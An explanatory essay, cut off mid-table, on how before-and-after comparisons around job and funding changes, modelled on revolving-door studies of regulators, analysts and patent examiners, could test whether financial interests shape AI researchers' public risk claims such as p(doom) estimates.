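# Job and funding changes as natural experiments on AI researchers' risk claims

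## What a before-and-after comparison can show

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI may become. Some state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives the extremes as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Many people who make such risk claims (public statements about how likely or how severe harm from advanced AI is) also have a financial stake in the subject. Some receive salaries and shares from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others depend on grants from philanthropists who give because they think AI is dangerous.

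Job and funding changes offer one way to find out whether financial interest affects what AI researchers say about risk. When a researcher joins or leaves a frontier lab, wins or loses a grant, or founds a company, their financial interest changes within weeks, while their temperament and training stay much the same. An investigator can compare what they said before and after the change. Economists have done this with financial regulators and stock analysts who change employers. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI researchers' risk claims, but there are case histories and feasible study designs.

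### Why a snapshot is not enough

The obvious alternative to a before-and-after comparison is to compare the views of lab employees and outsiders at a single point in time. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found a clear divide between researchers at frontier labs, who took seriously the idea that AI might automate AI research and then improve itself at an explosive rate, and academics, who were more doubtful.

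The interviewees offered several explanations for this. Sceptics said that labs answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. Lab researchers credited their first-hand experience of rapid progress. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture. Some people at labs said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for labs. If so, the labs may not have changed anyone's mind. All of these explanations fit the interviews. More interviews of the same sort would not show which is right, because the people who take a lab's money at any given time also differ from outsiders in what they know, whom they talk to and why they got the job.

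Differences in knowledge alone could produce a large gap between groups' views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A funder's choice of whom to support could also produce a gap. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds only researchers whose perspectives already suit it and then leaves them to work as they please. The funded group then leans the company's way even though none of its members has changed their mind. Affiliations are therefore hard to interpret. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls it a red flag that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article urging a high standard of evidence for AI regulation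 had undisclosed industry ties. Readers should have known about the ties, but we cannot tell from them whether those five would have written something different otherwise.

Psychologists who study expert witnesses have tested for influence and selection separately, and found both. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The files were identical, so the supposed employer must have made the difference. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties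 Hire Them?*, tested for selection by surveying 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.04 on a nine-point scale of support for capital punishment, against 3.33 for the 140 who would accept work from any side.

### Natural experiments and within-person comparisons

The expert-witness study was a true experiment because the investigators decided who got which employer. The equivalent for AI would assign researchers to labs, universities and charities by lottery, but nobody is going to run such a trial. The substitute is a natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control that changes one factor for some people and not for others. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the example of Scotland's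 minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there with trends in England, which had no such policy.

Whether a job change counts as a natural experiment depends on the definition. Craig and colleagues accept any outside event or process that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, so a job change qualifies. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, also requires that exposure depend on some external factor, so that each person could have ended up in either group. Even then, she argues, a natural experiment differs in kind from a randomised trial, because the investigator does not know the rule that sorted people. Job changes fit her definition poorly because the researcher chooses to apply, the lab chooses whom to hire, and both may act on the opinions under study.

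Some job moves are partly due to outside events. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. A study of risk claims could use acceptance to help isolate the effect of moving, but acceptance has only a weak effect on moves and might change a person's outlook even without one.

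What job moves do allow is a within-person comparison, which sets the same person at one time against the same person at another and so removes every fixed difference between people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, made one at Harvard, where Soares gave a talk on the dangers of advanced AI. They matched 89 audience members who answered the same question before and after. The mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a similar question was 16.2%. That gap of 34 points is nearly impossible to interpret, since the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed and more than two years had passed. The rise of 6 points is small by comparison but much easier to read: these are the same people, about an hour apart. (Some of it may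 still be politeness towards the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.)

A job move takes months or years, and in that time companies release new models and everyone's risk estimates may change. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that change would look like an effect of the job. Researchers can correct for this by following both movers, who change employer, funder or ownership stake during the study, and stayers, who do not.

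### Four explanations of a shift

If a mover's claims change more than the stayers' claims, there are four main possible explanations. They differ in when the shift should start and which way it should go.

1. The incentive changed the view. The person now gains from one answer and comes round to it. The shift should start when the money does, or somewhat earlier if the person is hoping for an offer, which economists call anticipation. It should be larger for larger stakes and fade once the stake is gone. Its direction should be whatever profits the new payer. For a frontier lab that direction is itself in dispute, because low estimates may ward off regulation while high ones advertise a powerful product.

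2. New information changed the view. Inside a lab, a researcher sees unreleased systems and internal safety work. The shift should begin after arrival, build up as the person learns, and outlast the job, since people who leave keep what they know. It could go up or down, but colleagues who see the same evidence should move the same way whatever their pay.

3. A changing view caused the move. This is the problem of selection. Someone who grows alarmed resigns; someone whose alarm fades, or who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world, applies to a lab. The shift should start before the move and point towards the destination, and the date of the move should mark no particular break.

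4. Only the freedom to speak changed. Scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. A leaver's claims should jump on the day the constraint lifts, towards whatever the employer discouraged, while private remarks and anonymous answers show no jump. A joiner may simply go quiet. Universities have constraints of their own: one of the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that academics fear losing funding if they discuss such scenarios.

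Real moves will often combine more than one of selection, incentive, information and freedom to speak. Someone who resigns in growing alarm may give up a salary and gain the freedom to speak at the same time. Selection is the easiest to spot, given enough statements from before the move. Incentive and information predict the same change when someone joins a lab but different changes when they leave, because a view shaped by the incentive should fade and one based on what they learned should last. Incentive and freedom to speak are the hardest to tell apart. Both change when someone leaves and may well shift their statements in the same direction, so public statements alone will seldom separate them.

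### The model and two worked examples

Investigators usually put movers and stayers together with a method called difference-in-differences: the movers' change minus the stayers' change over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its type. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the equation behind the simplest version. For risk claims it reads:

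claim = person effect + period effect + β × (after the move) + error

The claim is the probability that a given person states at a given date. The person effect covers everything fixed about that person, such as temperament and training. The period effect covers whatever shifts everyone's claims at that date, such as a startling new model. "After the move" equals 1 for movers once they have moved and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for stayers. β (beta), which the investigator wants to estimate, is the average number of percentage points by which the move changed the movers' claims. The error is everything else, such as a bad mood or an interviewer's odd phrasing.

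Subtracting a person's earlier claim from their later one removes the person effect. The difference for a stayer is the change in the period effect plus error, and for a mover it also includes β. Subtracting the stayers' difference from the movers' leaves β, apart from error.

Two invented cases show how much this matters.

| | Before | After | Change | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a lab | 10% | 6% | −4 | −4 − 5 = −9 |
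| Stays outside | 10% | 15% | +5 | |
| Leaves a lab | 10% | 25% | +15 | 15 − 10 = +5 |
| Stays at the lab | 10% | 20% | +10 | |

The joiner's risk estimate fell by 4 points, from 10% to 6%, while outsiders who also started at 10% rose to 15%. If the joiner would otherwise have followed them, the estimated effect of joining is −9 points, more than twice the visible change. For the leaver, the same correction makes the effect smaller. The leaver rose from 10% to 25%, but colleagues who kept their jobs rose to 20%, so the estimated effect of leaving is 5 points.

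Both estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without the move, the movers' average claim would have changed by as much as the stayers' did. Movers can start out more or less worried than stayers, because the person effect absorbs that difference, but the assumption fails if their claims were already changing at a different rate. Suppose that a year before the first reading, the leaver had said 5% and the colleagues 10%, and that at the first reading they all said 10%. The leaver's claim was already rising by 5 points per period relative to the colleagues', and one more period of the same drift would account for the entire estimate of +5. This is the pattern to expect when a changing view caused the move.

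With only one reading on each side of the move, an investigator cannot check whether claims were already drifting before it. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to study design, makes the same point about the method in general. An investigator with more readings can run an event study, which repeats the calculation separately for each period before and after the move, but Roth and colleagues warn that tests for earlier drift often miss it. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) prove in *Selection and parallel trends* that, without assumptions about why people move, parallel trends can hold in general only if everyone's claims would change by exactly the same amount without a move. Opinions about AI do not behave like that, so any such study needs an argument about why people moved.

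Other assumptions are easier to overlook. If the joiner had already lowered their estimate from 14% to 10% in the hope of an offer, the "before" figure includes part of the effect, and −9 understates it. If a prominent resignation alarms the colleagues who remain, the stayers no longer show what would have happened without the resignation. The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting estimate. If a mover goes from 2% to 4% while stayers go from 20% to 30%, the mover's estimate rises by 8 points less than the stayers', but it doubles while theirs rises by half.

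Economists have already used this method to study AI researchers' earnings and publishing, though not their risk claims. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) compared people who left universities for industry with people who moved between universities, since both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs. Earnings rose 63% more for those who went to industry, and within three years their chance of publishing a paper in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points relative to the others. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before they moved. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, a study of language-technology papers, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) suggest comparing authors' output and practices before and after they take up an industry affiliation. That comparison could naturally be extended to what authors say about risk.

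### Influence without the true risk

Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the comparison doesn't require knowing it. The probability, and any change in it, is the same for researchers who change jobs or funding and those who don't. Similarly, Murrie and colleagues could show that evaluators' beliefs about who employed them shifted their scores without finding out which offenders would reoffend.

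For the same reason, β cannot show whether the earlier or the later claim was closer to the truth. In the worked example, the estimate would be −9 whether the true probability were 5% or 20%. The joiner's 6% would be more accurate in the first case, and the outsiders' 15% in the second.

Researchers have an employer or a funder before a move as well as after it, so the "before" claim is not necessarily the more honest one. When a researcher leaves a safety charity for a lab, β measures the difference between the pressures at the two jobs. It may not measure pressure at all. If the researcher found good evidence inside the lab that the dangers are smaller than outsiders think, the 9 points reflect what they learned.

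## How revolving-door studies of regulators and analysts work

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* defines the revolving door as the movement of people between government and the private sector. Economists also use the phrase for financial analysts who take jobs at companies they used to rate. In both settings, people who judge companies may hope to be hired by one of them. Economists have looked for signs that this hope affects the judgements, and their methods are the nearest thing to a template for studying AI researchers' risk claims.

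Revolving-door studies have tested two main hypotheses. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Under the human-capital hypothesis, officials are tougher, because toughness shows skill to future employers. Which hypothesis holds depends on why employers hire former regulators. Regulators still in office have a reason to be lenient if law firms hire their former colleagues for their friends at the agency, or to repay favours. But if law firms want people who know how the agency builds a case, regulators have a reason to build strong ones.

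The same ambiguity applies to AI. A frontier lab may prefer recruits who worry little about its products, but it also hires safety researchers, who build their reputations by finding dangers. An investigator who assumed that applicants always understate the danger could completely misread some of them.

### Government lawyers who leave for law firms

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two hypotheses on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. They collected 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts from 1990 to 2007 and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. By 2011, when the data collection ended, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

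The researchers measured toughness by how much the SEC collected in damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They did not count wins because the SEC settled 93% of the cases, and a defendant may settle with either a weak prosecutor or an intimidating one.

DeHaan and colleagues couldn't observe which jobs lawyers hoped to get, so they used each lawyer's next job as a stand-in. Someone who ended up at a law firm had probably thought about such a job while still prosecuting. The researchers also scored how useful each lawyer's SEC experience would be to the new employer by counting how many of the cases in the study that firm had defended. A lawyer who joined Latham & Watkins, which had defended six of the cases, scored 6, and a lawyer who stayed at the SEC scored 0. A higher score should mean a stronger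 incentive under either hypothesis, so toughness should rise with the score if the human-capital hypothesis is right and fall if the rent-seeking hypothesis is right.

It rose. Lawyers who left for law firms of any kind differed little from the rest, except that they obtained larger damages in the cases where the SEC collected any. The clear differences were among those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An increase in the score from about the 50th to the 75th percentile went with 28% higher damages, again in cases with any damages. It also went with a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. (The last result is the shakiest: its z-statistic was 1.88, a little short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require.)

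deHaan and colleagues then looked at situations where the temptation to go easy should be greatest, and found a few signs of rent-seeking. Among lawyers bound for these specialist firms, those based in Washington, where the SEC has its headquarters and contacts are most valuable, were less likely than the others to have criminal proceedings alongside their cases. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Neither pattern appeared in the other two outcomes.

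The main result could also arise because able lawyers both get tougher outcomes and attract better offers, even if the hope of a job changed nothing they did. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for elite law degrees, experience and each lawyer's predicted chance of leaving, and the result held, but these adjustments capture only ability that shows on a CV. Lawyers could also help a company by never bringing a case, which would be hard to detect because the SEC does not publish the cases it drops. The researchers looked separately at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act, and found no sign of leniency there either.

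They also compared departing lawyers' last year at the SEC with the same lawyers' earlier years. This required cases from both periods, which left only 15 of the 336 people in the original data set, with 54 lawyer-case records between them. The outcomes showed no detectable difference, but a sample of 15 could easily miss a real one.

*Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015), published in the same journal issue as the study's final version, examined how the study measured both the incentive and enforcement quality. Hayes called the work interesting and creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". She seems right about cause and effect, since the design does not separate ambition from ability. The study's descriptive results still count against the view that departing lawyers routinely pursue their cases less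 aggressively.

### Influence that reaches everyone

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has a different objection to studies of this kind. In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, it argued that the revolving door can "shape the culture and ethos of employees throughout the SEC" in ways that are hard to measure. POGO was responding to Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC who took a job reportedly worth more than $5 million a year at a law firm that represents clients before the agency. Khuzami had called the revolving door a "myth" and cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers as evidence that it does not weaken enforcement.

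A serious problem for any comparison of movers and stayers is that it can miss industry influence that affects both groups. If everyone at an agency absorbs the industry's outlook, including those who never leave, movers and stayers will be equally lenient, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the industry has no influence.

An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, gives a possible example. SEC lawyers rarely move to the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though the work is similar and can pay very well. None of the ten leading firms of this type employed anyone with recent SEC experience to do its traditional work. The article's author suggests "cultural capture": SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who despise shareholder lawsuits, and may have picked up that attitude without being offered anything.

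Influence may also last longer than the job that produced it. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied indirect ties between industry and the SEC staff who review company filings. In Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, they warn that professional loyalties may outlast a mandated one- or two-year gap. A view that persists after someone leaves a frontier lab is therefore weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it first appears, because loyalty to old colleagues could also sustain it.

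### Analysts who rate their future employers

A more precise test compares how an evaluator treats a future employer with how they treat other firms. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) did this with credit analysts, who grade how likely companies are to repay their debts and often go to work for companies they have graded. Before switching jobs, departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to the ratings other agencies gave the same companies. There was no sign that they did the same for the other firms they covered.

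Those two findings together exclude several innocent explanations. An analyst who had become more optimistic about the economy, or more generous by temperament, would have raised every company's ratings. A real improvement in the company's finances should have raised the other agencies' ratings too. If the analyst had spotted good news before anyone else, the ratings should have become a better guide to the company's credit, but market measures of credit quality indicated that they became a worse one. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, estimated a modest bias of roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings.

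Stock analysts behave in much the same way. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) studied analysts who joined a company they covered. In the year before the move, their earnings forecasts, target prices and buy-or-sell recommendations all shifted in ways that would please the future employer. In the study's 2014 draft, Lourie found that, compared with other analysts, they became more optimistic about the company that hired them and more pessimistic about other firms. He read hundreds of their reports and found none that disclosed the conflict of interest.

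The growing pessimism about other firms complicates the comparison. Suppose an analyst raises the target price of a future employer by 4% and lowers the targets of the other firms they cover by 3%, while other analysts change nothing. Comparing the future employer with those other firms gives a gap of 7 percentage points, but the analyst has favoured the employer by only 4%. An investigator also needs other analysts' targets for the same firms, to separate optimism about the employer from pessimism about the rest.

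Cornaggia and colleagues and Lourie both started from people who changed jobs. Horton, Serafeim and Wu instead studied analysts who cover banks, and so cover many of their potential employers. Kempf (2017) reports in a draft of her own study that these analysts tended to issue optimistic forecasts early in the year and pessimistic ones late in the year, especially when forecasting a potential employer's earnings. A low forecast late in the year is easier for a bank's executives to beat. Horton, Serafeim and Wu's design includes people who wanted a job and never got one, whom a study of movers would miss.

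### The same analysts, tougher overall and kinder to one bank

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found support for both hypotheses in one group of analysts. She tracked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and examined 24,406 of their ratings, issued between 2000 and 2009, of securities built from mortgages and other loans. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank of the kind that assembles and sells such securities.

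At Moody's, a separate team monitors each security and changes the rating if the first one no longer fits. Kempf used this to measure quality, counting the gap between an analyst's first rating and the monitoring team's rating three years later as the analyst's error. A security that started at the top grade and fell three grades in that time would count as an error of three. She then compared analysts who had rated the same type of security in the same half-year, so that they all faced roughly the same market.

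Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to leave for a prestigious bank, a 78% increase on a low base. As with the SEC result, this raises the question of whether the hope of a bank job made analysts more careful or banks picked people who were already good.

Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy when bank jobs were easier to get with the same analyst's accuracy when they were harder to get. She measured opportunity in two ways. The first was sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. The second was whether colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different products were leaving for banks, which suggests that the job market was good for people at that career stage. Results were similar with both measures. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by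 38% to 44%. Fixed differences in talent cannot explain this improvement, because each analyst was compared with themselves.

The same analysts also did favours for banks, or at least benefited from appearing to. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's overall chances of a bank job, but rating a particular bank's deals optimistically raised the chance of a job at that bank. According to ProMarket's account of an earlier draft, departing analysts rated their future employers' securities as accurately as other securities until their final year, when their accuracy on their future employers' securities began to decline.

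Kempf uses this to explain why studies reach conflicting results. Studies that compare all the work of people who leave with that of people who stay tend to find that the leavers were tougher or better. Studies that look only at how people treated the firm that later hired them tend to find leniency. Both results can hold because people can demonstrate skill in all their work but can please a particular employer in only a small part of it. In AI, a researcher who wants a job at one lab might criticize the industry rigorously but be unusually gentle about that lab. Averaging all their statements would hide this leniency.

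### Patent examiners

US patent examiners are a particularly convenient group to study. The patent office sorts applications by technology and then distributes them more or less at random among the examiners in each specialist group. Examiners make their decisions largely alone, even when they are junior, and many soon leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. In simplified form, their model is:

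patent granted = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + β × (this firm later hires this examiner) + error

The examiner effect accounts for how generous an examiner is in general, and the firm effect accounts for how good a law firm's applications usually are. β is then the extra chance of a patent when an examiner handles an application from the firm that will later hire them. The estimate of β was 8.5 percentage points, compared with an overall grant rate of 63%.

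Two explanations for this don't involve an examiner trying to please a firm. An examiner may like a firm's work, and so approve its applications and later apply for a job there. Or an examiner who happens to receive a run of good applications from one firm may form a high opinion of it. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests to distinguish these explanations from an attempt to please.

The first test left out the firm that later hired the patent examiner and covered only its neighbours. An examiner who wants to live in Chicago cannot know which Chicago firm will have an opening, and so has a reason to treat them all favourably. Examiners were 5.0 percentage points more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same postcode area as their eventual employer.

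Examiners favoured their future employers by an average of 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners have no reason to like a firm's work twice as much when the economy booms, but they do have more to gain from pleasing a possible employer when employers are hiring.

A third test used the location of the examiners' old universities. People, including these examiners, often take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who later left the patent office had granted more patents to firms near their old university, but those who stayed had not. The examiners chose their universities before they saw any applications, so the applications cannot have shaped their preference for working nearby. Local loyalty is also an unlikely explanation, because the examiners who stayed would probably have shown it too.

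The researchers could also check the quality of the examiners' decisions, because later patents cite earlier ones that proved useful. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations than comparable patents. If the examiners had merely been quick to recognise good inventions, these patents should not have received fewer citations. But the patents that departing examiners granted to everybody else received slightly more citations than patents granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about drawing conclusions from that difference, but it resembles what Kempf found at Moody's.

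They also point out that none of this requires a secret deal. A person may avoid annoying someone they will soon want a job from. That would be enough in AI too, where a researcher may know most of the people who could hire them.

### Changes in the rules on leaving

Most of these studies infer a person's incentive from a job they later took. An official who hoped for an industry job but never got one therefore counts as a stayer. If that hope changes people's behaviour, some stayers will have changed theirs too, so comparing them with leavers understates the effect.

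Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to observe officials' hopes of a later job while they were still in government. For a year after leaving, US officials whose basic pay reached a certain threshold may not contact their old agency to influence its decisions, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. As far as the researchers know, crossing the threshold has no other consequence. An official who accepts lower pay to stay just below it is therefore giving up money to protect a later job prospect.

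Many federal employees seem to keep their salaries below the threshold. In the records of 22 million employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an unusual number of salaries just below it in 35 agencies. They estimate that 31% of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive to stay below the threshold, and that they gave up about $11,000 each on average. Some turned down promotions.

A rule change provided a good check on this interpretation. The SEC had exempted many of its managers from the restriction, arguing that it made recruitment difficult. According to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the agency ended the exemption in October 2013 after criticism from its inspector general. Salaries at the SEC clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended, when managers first had a reason to stay under it.

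Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered 25 agencies to write 451 new financial rules and so made their staff more valuable to industry. With a difference-in-differences comparison, they found that clustering in the affected agencies rose by 6 to 10 percentage points relative to unaffected agencies.

The next step in their argument is weaker. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and the ones they did impose were cheaper, which fits the rent-seeking hypothesis. But the investigators stress that these agencies differ from the rest in many ways, and some of those differences could reduce regulation on their own. The study gives strong evidence that officials care about outside jobs, but only suggestive evidence that this makes them lenient.

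### Economists who work for central banks

All of these people make decisions about particular firms. Central-bank economists are closer to AI researchers, because they publish research on whether their own employer's policies work. Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and Pástor (2021), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale buying of bonds to stimulate the economy. Papers by central-bank economists reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics, and their abstracts used more positive language. Central-bank economists who reported larger effects on output later had better careers.

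Staff at a frontier lab who write about the safety of its models are clearly in a similar position, but the evidence has gaps. The difference between central bankers and academics comes from a cross-sectional comparison, so selection, inside knowledge or pressure from managers could each explain it. The investigators' survey of central banks did find that managers were often closely involved in research. The link with careers is more informative because it shows that one kind of answer is associated with a reward, but it does not show that anyone changed their answer to get it.

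### What carries over to AI researchers

Four devices from these studies could serve in a study of risk claims, though for now they are only proposals.

The simplest approach is to look at the year before the move, when a future lab employee's expectations may have changed but their salary, inside knowledge and freedom to speak have not. Selection could still explain a shift in their risk claims that year, so timing alone does not isolate the effect of hoping for an offer.

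Comparing the future employer with other firms helps with that. Suppose that a researcher publicly scores two labs' safety practices out of ten:

| | Lab A, earlier | Lab A, just before the move | Lab B, earlier | Lab B, just before the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who will join Lab A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Colleagues who stay outside | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The researcher's score for Lab A rose by 3 points and their score for Lab B by 1, a difference of 2. The colleagues' scores for both labs rose by 1, a difference of 0. The estimate of special favour towards Lab A is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 points. A general rise in optimism about AI would have raised both labs' scores and cancelled out.

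The calculation works only for claims about particular companies, so it can't be applied to a p(doom), where a low figure is equally convenient for every lab. Even for claims about companies, it will understate the effect if the researcher favours every lab that might hire them. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's study, examiners favoured their future employers by 8.5 points and neighbouring firms by 5.0. Treating the neighbouring firms as a neutral benchmark would therefore have hidden more than half of the effect.

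A third method compares colleagues who judge the same thing at the same time, as Kempf did with analysts rating the same type of security. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be researchers who answer the same survey question in the same month, or outside experts who assess the same model before its release. News and the wording of the question would then affect everyone alike. However, unlike patent examiners, who receive their applications at random, AI researchers do not receive their questions at random. Those who agree to assess a lab's model may already be on good terms with the lab.

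The fourth approach uses rule changes, and it may be the most convincing because they alter the stakes for people who have not chosen to change jobs. For example, if a government AI institute introduced a one-year ban on joining frontier labs, an investigator could compare its staff's risk claims before and after with those of staff at a similar institute that had no ban. The staff would not have chosen when the ban began, and their views on AI would not have caused it. However, such rules are rare, and each one affects few people.

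The business-cycle test works poorly for AI labs, even though their hiring also rises and falls. It works for patents because whether an invention deserves one has nothing to do with how many lawyers are finding jobs that year. But labs tend to hire most when AI is advancing fast, and rapid progress may change anyone's estimate of the danger, whether or not they want a job.

### Where the comparison breaks down

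The most important difference between these studies and a study of AI researchers is the data. An examiner must approve or reject every application that arrives, a credit analyst must grade every security on a fixed scale, and somebody records the date. AI researchers choose whether, when and in what terms to comment on risk. One may give a probability of extinction in a podcast, call the risk "serious" in an essay a year later, and then say nothing for two years. That silence is hard to interpret. Missing cases also complicate studies of SEC lawyers, but the problem is larger for AI researchers because most of what they think about risk never becomes a public statement.

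Studies of finance and patents can also check judgements against later outcomes, such as whether borrowers default, whether Moody's revises its ratings, and whether inventors cite a patent. Investigators could therefore show not only that people treated future employers differently, but that the favourable judgements were worse. SEC cases have no such benchmark. Kempf notes that the right level of harshness for a lawyer or a judge is unknown, which makes it hard to tell whether employers are hiring for skill or for bias. Most claims about AI risk also lack a benchmark.

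These studies also need large samples, because a bias of 10% of a standard deviation, like the one in credit ratings, is detectable only with a great many ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions, of which only about 7% came from examiners who later became patent practitioners. A prominent AI researcher may have made only a handful of comparable statements in a career.

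## Turning public statements about AI risk into data

To run a difference-in-differences calculation, an investigator needs a number for each person at each date. They have to decide what to count in AI researchers' interviews, essays, papers and social media posts.

### Four components of a risk claim

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned to warn the public about AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, said Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

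Hubinger's short post combined a probability, a date and a judgement of a company. Other risk claims include a policy as well. An investigator should score four components separately:

- the probability of catastrophe;
- the date by which it might come;
- the policy the person favours, such as a pause or compulsory testing;
- the person's judgement of a particular company's conduct.

One component can change without the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25% in October 2023. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Between those dates, he called slowing down "the last thing we wanna do" in an interview transcribed by the newsletter Obsolete. But in July 2026 he signed a letter asking for help to build the tools for a slowdown.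 His preferred policy seems to have changed much more than his estimate of the risk.

Survey answers also fit poorly on a single scale of alarm. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% of experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

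An invented example shows the damage that merging can do. A researcher leaves a lab after managers cancel a safety test. An investigator scores the researcher's statements on each component, from 0 for no alarm to 10 for extreme alarm:

| | Before leaving | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (10% both times) | 4 | 4 |
| Date (the 2030s both times) | 5 | 5 |
| Policy (compulsory testing both times) | 5 | 5 |
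| The lab's conduct ("careful", then "reckless") | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

If colleagues who stayed at the lab remain at 4, the averages give an estimated effect of +2, and the investigator concludes that leaving a lab makes researchers more afraid of AI. But this researcher thinks exactly what they thought before about AI, and has merely stopped trusting an employer. (In a real case, lost trust might also raise the probability, since a careless lab is more dangerous. Separate scores would show that too.)

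### What a p(doom) figure refers to

Stated p(doom) figures look like the obvious measure because they are already numbers. Unfortunately, they are often probabilities of different things. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, gave two very different figures in one podcast interview, which Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. Here they are beside Hubinger's and Amodei's:

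| | Figure | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe for civilisation, including through misuse or conflict | Not stated | None stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists |
| Christiano, same interview | 10–20% | AI takeover, with many or most humans dead | Not stated | None stated |

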